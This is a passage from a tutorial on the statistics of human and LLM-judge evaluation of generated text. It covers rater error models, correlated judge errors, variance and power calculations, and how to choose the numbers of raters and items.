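Suppose 20% of all summaries contain an error, Rater 1 passes a summary and Rater 2 flags it. If it has an error, this combination has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0120. If it has none, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0128. The chance of an error is therefore 0.0120 / (0.0120 + 0.0128), or 48%. The other combinations work the same way:

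| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | 97% |
| passes | flags | 48% |
| flags | passes | 31% |
| passes | passes | 1% |

A majority vote would count both disagreements as ties, but the model gives more weight to a flag from Rater 2, who rarely raises false alarms.

Researchers can estimate the matrices without knowing the true answers. The software starts with the majority answer for each text and works out how often each rater matches it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Two raters are not enough, because their yes-or-no answers give only three independent proportions and the model has five unknowns: two for each rater and the overall error rate. Three raters give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is enough if they judge the same texts and do better than chance.

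Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied a model of this kind to crowdworkers' labels for the meanings of words. They argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. A rater with a consistent bias lowers agreement but still provides useful information once the model has estimated the bias.

The method is hard to use on scales with many categories. On a seven-point scale, each rater's matrix has 49 cells, too many to estimate from a small study. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's model with a simpler model, GLAD, which gives each rater a single ability and each text a difficulty. GLAD needs less data, but it can't represent a rater who misses many errors but rarely raises false alarms.

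### When raters make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose 20% of summaries contain an error, and each of three raters misses 30% of these and raises no false alarms. If their misses are independent, only 0.7% of the summaries that all three pass contain an error. If they all miss the same errors, the figure is 7%. The raters then agree on every summary, so the model estimates that they make no mistakes and that 14% of summaries contain an error.

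Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models that judged which of two responses was better. They used five models with two prompts each, making ten judges, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. With *n* judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is:

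effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

These ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were right 91 to 93% of the time, but because their errors correlated at 0.56, they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These figures don't apply directly to people, although human raters who share a guideline or a shortcut can also make correlated errors.

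Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. For human raters, gold items can serve as this set. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that treats agreement as possible evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements arrive.

### When to correct, retrain or redesign

| What the ratings show | What to do |
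|---|---|
| Stable differences in severity, with enough shared texts | Correct the scores, if raters did unequal shares of the systems |
| One rater is erratic, or uses far less of the scale than others do on the same texts | Retrain the rater and collect new ratings |
| Many raters are erratic on the same criterion | Rewrite the guideline |
| Thresholds are out of order for most raters | Merge or redefine the points on the scale |
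| Different groups scored different systems, with no shared texts | Collect ratings of shared texts |
| Most raters miss the same gold items | Change the task or recruit raters with other skills |

With a balanced workload, a ranking doesn't need correcting for severity, and doing so could add error from imprecise estimates.

It isn't always obvious whether the rater or the instructions are at fault. In the WMT calibration sets, some raters used the whole slider and others stayed close to its labelled marks. Knowles and Lo consider both reasonable readings of the instructions, so the organisers would need to clarify how to use the slider before retraining anyone.

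To identify unusual raters, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% on each measure. With 15 raters, this rule would normally flag the harshest and the most lenient person even if all 15 were nearly identical. A better rule would flag raters who could change the result by more than a set amount, such as half the smallest difference between systems that the study needs to detect.

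A rater's severity may change after retraining, so the statistical model should treat ratings from before and after as coming from two different people, linked through texts that other raters also scored. Researchers who publish corrected scores should also publish the raw scores and report which systems changed rank, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the correction.

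## How many raters and items, and who rates what

Elangovan and colleagues count small samples among the causes of non-random inconsistency. The error from a small sample is random in that a new sample would probably err in another direction, but when the same few raters judge every item, their biases affect the whole study. If two of three raters happen to like system A's formal style, A's score will be too high, and it will still be too high if the same three people rate another thousand items.

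*Bias Decreases in Proportion to the Number of Annotators* (Artstein and Poesio, 2005) shows that the choice between two ways of calculating chance agreement matters less as the number of raters grows. Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater gives each label, while other coefficients pool these rates across raters. If one rater says yes to 80% of items and another to 60%, chance agreement is 0.56 by the first method and 0.58 by the second. With ten raters, five like each of these, the difference shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002, because it is inversely proportional to the number of raters minus one.

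### A formula for comparing two systems

Suppose two systems each write a text for the same N inputs, so that each system has N items. R raters share the work equally, and each item gets K ratings. Whoever rates one system's text for an input also rates the other's. The variance of the observed gap between the two averages is then:

variance = 2 × (a/N + b/R + c/(N × K))

Here *a* is the system-by-item variance, which is large if each system does well on different inputs. *b* is the system-by-rater variance, which is large if raters prefer different systems, and *c* is the residual variance. Rater severity and input difficulty don't appear because they affect both systems equally.

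The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the gap. Here are three ways to spend 600 ratings per system, with a = 0.20, b = 0.05 and c = 0.60:

| Items per system (N) | Ratings per item (K) | Raters (R) | Standard error | Share of variance from raters' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 0.15 | 74% |
| 600 | 1 | 6 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 600 | 1 | 30 | 0.08 | 56% |

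Spreading the ratings over six times as many items barely reduces the standard error, because most of the error comes from having only six raters. With six raters, the standard error would not fall below 0.13 even if the number of items were unlimited. Dividing the same number of ratings among 30 people nearly halves the error.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found the same kind of limit with language models as judges. Below a certain number of judges, no number of items was enough to reach the target reliability. Adding a third judge also stabilized rankings more than doubling the number of items did.

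The number of raters matters less if a few of them provide most of the ratings, as often happens on crowdsourcing sites. If rater *r* provides a share p(r) of the ratings, the term b/R becomes b × Σ p(r)². Suppose three of the 30 raters provide 20% each and the other 27 share the remaining 40% equally. This term is then as large as it would be with about eight raters who each did the same amount, and the standard error rises from 0.08 to 0.12. Capping the number of items per person prevents this.

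### Testing designs on real translations

Riley and colleagues drew their simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from 181 documents. Seven professionals rated the English-German translations and six rated the English-Chinese ones, in panels of three.

Their measure of stability, the stable ranking probability, is the probability that a repeat study keeps the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study, even if the differences in the repeat are not significant.

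This is a strict test. If the first study finds 20 significant differences and each independently has a 97% chance of holding, all 20 will hold only 54% of the time. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict test because some systems were so far apart that almost any study would rank them correctly, and measures such as rank correlation mostly reflected those easy cases. But a study too small to find any significant difference would pass automatically.

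| Design choice | Effect on stability | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| One rater judges all systems' translations of a document | Large improvement over no rule | Strongly recommended |
| Raters do equal shares of the work | Better for English-German, worse for English-Chinese | Recommended, with clear guidelines and training |
| Z-scores | Small to modest improvement in a well-designed study, larger in an uneven one | Weakly recommended |
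| One rating per item instead of two, for the same total | Better for both language pairs | One rating |

The two language pairs gave opposite results on workload. The English-Chinese raters agreed less about individual documents than the English-German raters did (a rank correlation of 0.29 against 0.40), but more about the overall ranking (0.85 against 0.69). When one English-Chinese rater did nearly all of a panel's work, the ranking was much the same whichever rater it was. Splitting the documents among three raters left each with too few for their disagreements to average out. Riley and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive noise, which better guidelines and training should reduce.

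The result on single ratings fits the formula. If the number of ratings and raters is fixed, c/(N × K) and b/R stay the same, and a/N is smallest when every rating goes to a new item. Riley and colleagues drew new documents for each simulated study to make the comparison fair. Otherwise, pairs of double-rated studies would have shared more ratings and looked more stable than they were.

However, every simulated study drew on the same six or seven people, so the results show how much a ranking depends on which of them rates which document, but not what a new group would conclude. The English-Chinese result is therefore weak support for giving one person most of the work, since that person's preferences would then decide the ranking. Riley and colleagues also acknowledge that a design can make rankings more stable but less accurate.

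### Why other researchers recommend ten or more ratings per item

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) seem to recommend the opposite in *Forest vs Tree*. They found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough, but almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and say that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough.

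Their raters labelled social media posts and chatbot conversations rather than scoring the output of competing systems. The researchers compared two simulated models, one that answered as people did and one with errors added, by how well each matched those labels. They then used the simulator to find how many ratings a study needed to tell the two apart.

The answer depended on what "matching" meant. One measure checked whether a model gave the same label as the majority of raters. Another, total variation, compared the full spread of answers. If 60% of people call a reply unsafe and a model predicts 90%, the total variation is 0.30, although both have the same majority label. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that separated the models, followed by the best number per item:

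| What people labelled | Majority label | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 in all, 1 per item | 1,000 in all, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 in all, 1 per item | 500 in all, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness of posts, in 21 countries | 2,500 in all, 2 per item | 1,000 in all, 140 per item |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 in all, 1 per item | 250 in all, 40 per item |
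| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 in all, 100 per item | 250 in all, 240 per item |

Matching the majority label usually required only one or two ratings per item, which is close to Riley and colleagues' advice. The tweets with 12 categories were an exception, perhaps because a single rating doesn't reliably show which of 12 answers is most common.

Measuring the spread needs many ratings because random error makes even a perfect model look wrong. Suppose 60% of people would call each reply unsafe. Model A correctly predicts 60%, and model B predicts 80%. Averaged over many replies, their measured errors would be:

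| Raters per reply | Model A's error | Model B's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points | 29 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 20 points | 16 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |

With three raters, the measured share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it never equals model A's correct prediction. The difference counts against the model whether the measured share is too high or too low, so these errors don't cancel out across replies. More replies would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. An average score doesn't have this problem, because ratings that are too high offset ratings that are too low.

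*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with numerical ratings. The study measured how far each model's average answer was from the average human rating of the same item. Even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few, and a study with 1,000 items needed at least 25 per item. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could help.

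They also tried counting the items on which each model came closer, and concluded that this measure benefits more from extra items than from extra ratings. Their results are less clear, because for a moderate difference between the models, the smallest total number of ratings that sufficed used 100 ratings per item in six of seven datasets.

The low totals in these studies depend on two favourable assumptions. One is that a few items can represent all the others. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation that adds error to a model at random, but a real system may fail only on legal questions or long documents, and a sample of eight items could easily include none of those.

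The other assumption is that ratings of different items are independent, as if nobody rated more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by tracking each person across items. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models on majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500. In the chatbot data, detecting a smaller difference took 25,000 ratings with the independence assumption, and 50,000 were not enough without it.

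So the right number of ratings per item depends on what the study estimates:

| What the study estimates | Sensible design |
|---|---|
| Each system's average score | One rating per item, with many items and many raters |
| How often models match the majority label | One or two ratings per item if there are few categories, more if there are many |
| The range of opinion on each item | Dozens of ratings per item, and enough items to cover the kinds of input that matter |
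| The quality of individual items, for example to test an automatic metric | Several ratings per item, depending on how noisy they are |

Most evaluations of generated text compare average scores, so they belong in the first row.

### Why ratings by the same person aren't independent

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 95 human evaluations in 58 summarization papers from 2017 to 2019 to see how researchers test whether one system is better than another. For 58 of the 95 evaluations, the total number of raters was missing, so a description like "three ratings for each of 100 summaries" could mean three people or 300. About half the evaluations had no statistical test, and most of the others used one that treats every rating as independent.

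Such a test can produce far too many false positives. In the example with a = 0.20, b = 0.05 and c = 0.60, if three people each rate all 100 items from both systems, the true standard error of the gap is 0.20. A paired t-test on the item averages would estimate it as 0.09, because the test accounts for how the gap varies from item to item but not for how it would change with other raters. If the systems were equally good, the test would find a significant difference nearly 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

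Steen and Markert obtained almost the same figure from real ratings. They had 60 crowdworkers judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four by systems and one by a person, for coherence and repetition. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five and gave each block its own group of three raters. They then built a statistical model from these ratings, set the systems in it to be equally good, and used it to simulate new studies with three ratings per summary.

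With three raters in total, standard tests reported a false difference in about 40% of studies, eight times the intended rate. With 60 raters, the rate was still about three percentage points too high. In the emoji study, 19 of 28 differences were significant until the researchers used a test that allowed for other possible raters.

### Mixed-effects models and a simpler alternative

A mixed-effects model includes the differences between raters in the test. In its basic form, it divides each score into these parts:

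score = system average + rater severity + rater's preference for the system + input difficulty + system's fit to the input + remainder

The system average is a fixed effect because the researchers want to compare these particular systems. The rater and input terms are random effects, so that the conclusions can extend to other raters and inputs. The model estimates how much raters and inputs vary, and the test compares the gap between systems with the gap that a new sample of raters and inputs could produce by chance.

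A statistical model of the ratings needs to include raters' preferences for particular systems as well as their severity. If every rater scores both systems equally often, severity cancels out of the comparison, so a model that adds only severity will still produce too many false positives. Steen and Markert included both, and used an ordinal model that doesn't assume equal steps between scores. No model can make up for a tiny panel, though, because three people provide very little information about how much raters differ.

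A simpler alternative is to average ratings until the results are independent. If each of 30 raters judges both systems on their own 20 inputs, the researchers can calculate each rater's average gap between the systems and run an ordinary t-test on the 30 averages. If several raters share inputs, as in Steen and Markert's blocks, the researchers can average over each block instead. They have to plan who rates what, because raters who take as many items as they like will overlap in ways that can leave no independent groups.

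*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes models and power calculations for psychology experiments in which samples of people respond to samples of words or pictures.

### Power

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With a true gap of 0.3 points, the three designs in the first table have a power of about 51%, 58% and 97%. The first two figures are slightly too high, because six raters give only a rough estimate of how much raters vary.

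In Steen and Markert's simulations, statistical power fell sharply when fewer people did the same number of ratings. For the same total number of ratings, giving each rater their own articles always gave more power than having several people rate the same summaries. In samples of the real ratings, it was also at least as reliable, and usually more so. The evidence for rating each item once covers more than one kind of task and rater, since Steen and Markert's crowdworkers judged summaries and Riley and colleagues' professionals marked errors in translations.

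Steen and Markert's raters also produced stable averages despite agreeing poorly on individual summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the criterion and format, so researchers who applied Krippendorff's cut-off would have discarded all of the ratings. But when Steen and Markert split the study into halves that shared no raters or articles, the systems' scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98.

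*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons between a new system and its best rival, from 41 papers at a leading 2019 conference. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. Card and colleagues then used several large datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary, and simulated studies of different sizes.

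Card and colleagues found that, with the variation in most of their datasets, three raters and 100 items were too few to detect a difference between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item. They recommend using more raters and more items than researchers normally do.

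Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose system A is really 0.1 points better than system B, and a study uses the design with six raters and 100 items. The observed gap must be at least about 0.3 points to be significant, so any significant gap in A's favour is at least three times the true one. About 4% of the significant results would favour B.

Pairwise choices need a similar calculation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recommends about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the difference between a system's win rate and 50%. In its example, a system won 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, so δ is 0.06 and the main study needs 731 judgements. But the margin of error in a pilot of 50 is about 14 percentage points, so the true win rate could easily be 50% or 65%. It is safer to base the calculation on the smallest advantage that would matter than on the advantage seen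 in the pilot.

The formula also treats judgements as independent. If two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, 731 judgements by ten people give only as much information as about 160 independent ones, while 731 judgements by 73 people give as much as about 500.

### From a pilot to a final design

Suppose researchers want to compare the average scores of two systems, and a gap below 0.2 points would not change their decision. For 80% power to detect a 0.2-point gap, the standard error of the difference must be no more than 0.2/2.8, or 0.071.

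They first need estimates of *a*, *b* and *c* from a pilot, using the methods for estimating variance components. Ten raters could each score both systems on the same 20 inputs, making 400 ratings. The pilot raters must overlap because nobody can separate *b* from the other sources of variation if each person rates a single item. If the estimates match the earlier example, the formula gives these options for the main study, with one rating per item:

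| Raters | Items needed per system |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 20 | 15,680 |
| 30 | 905 |
| 40 | 615 |
| 60 | 466 |

The researchers should therefore choose the number of raters first. Going from 20 to 30 raters saves more than 14,000 items per system, while going from 40 to 60 saves about 150. Recruiting and training raters also costs money, so 30 or 40 would be a reasonable choice here.

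Ten pilot raters give only a rough estimate of *b*. An estimate of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.17, and at 0.17 the study would need more than 65 raters. The researchers can plan for a value above the estimate, use figures from similar earlier studies, or set a rule in advance for adding raters if *b* turns out to be larger. The rule should depend only on how much raters vary, not on which system is ahead.

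The remaining steps are:

1. Simulate the whole study on a computer. Generate scores with the assumed variances and the planned assignment of raters, run the planned test, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power. With the true gap set to zero, the share should be close to 5%.
2. Assign inputs to raters at random, in equal numbers. Each rater judges both systems' texts for their inputs, in random order and without the systems' names.
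3. Add a small set of inputs that everyone rates, if the researchers need to check severity or agreement. Allow for these extra ratings in the budget and in the analysis.
4. Fix the number of ratings, the test and the rules for excluding raters before the main study begins. A team that keeps adding ratings until the result is significant will eventually find a difference between equally good systems.
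5. Publish the number of raters, items and ratings per item, each rater's share of the work, and the anonymized ratings.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), the first version of the form for recording how a study was run, also asks for the results of a power calculation and the script used to run it.

If the budget can't cover the planned study, researchers can design it to detect a larger difference and report the size of that difference. When a study can detect only gaps of 0.5 points or more, finding no significant gap doesn't show that two systems are equally good.

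### A large pool of the wrong people

Every calculation so far assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose judgement matters. Suppose two systems write health leaflets, and half of the readers are over 60. Younger readers score system A 0.3 points higher, and older readers score system B 0.3 points higher, so the systems tie across all readers. If 90% of the rater pool is under 60, A will lead by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.24 points on average. That lead might look significant with 30 raters and almost certainly will with 3,000, even though the leaflets' readers as a whole rate the systems equally.

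Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found that raters from the same demographic group tend to be biased in similar ways. One possible remedy is to ask raters how they think other people would judge a text, which reduced the systematic differences between groups in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (2024). But more agreement between groups doesn't necessarily mean more accurate ratings, because raters may misjudge what people outside their own group think.

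Researchers can also weight the ratings so that each age group counts for half. However, if only three of 30 raters are older, half the result would then depend on those three people. Recruiting 15 people from each age group takes no more ratings and brings the expected gap back to zero.
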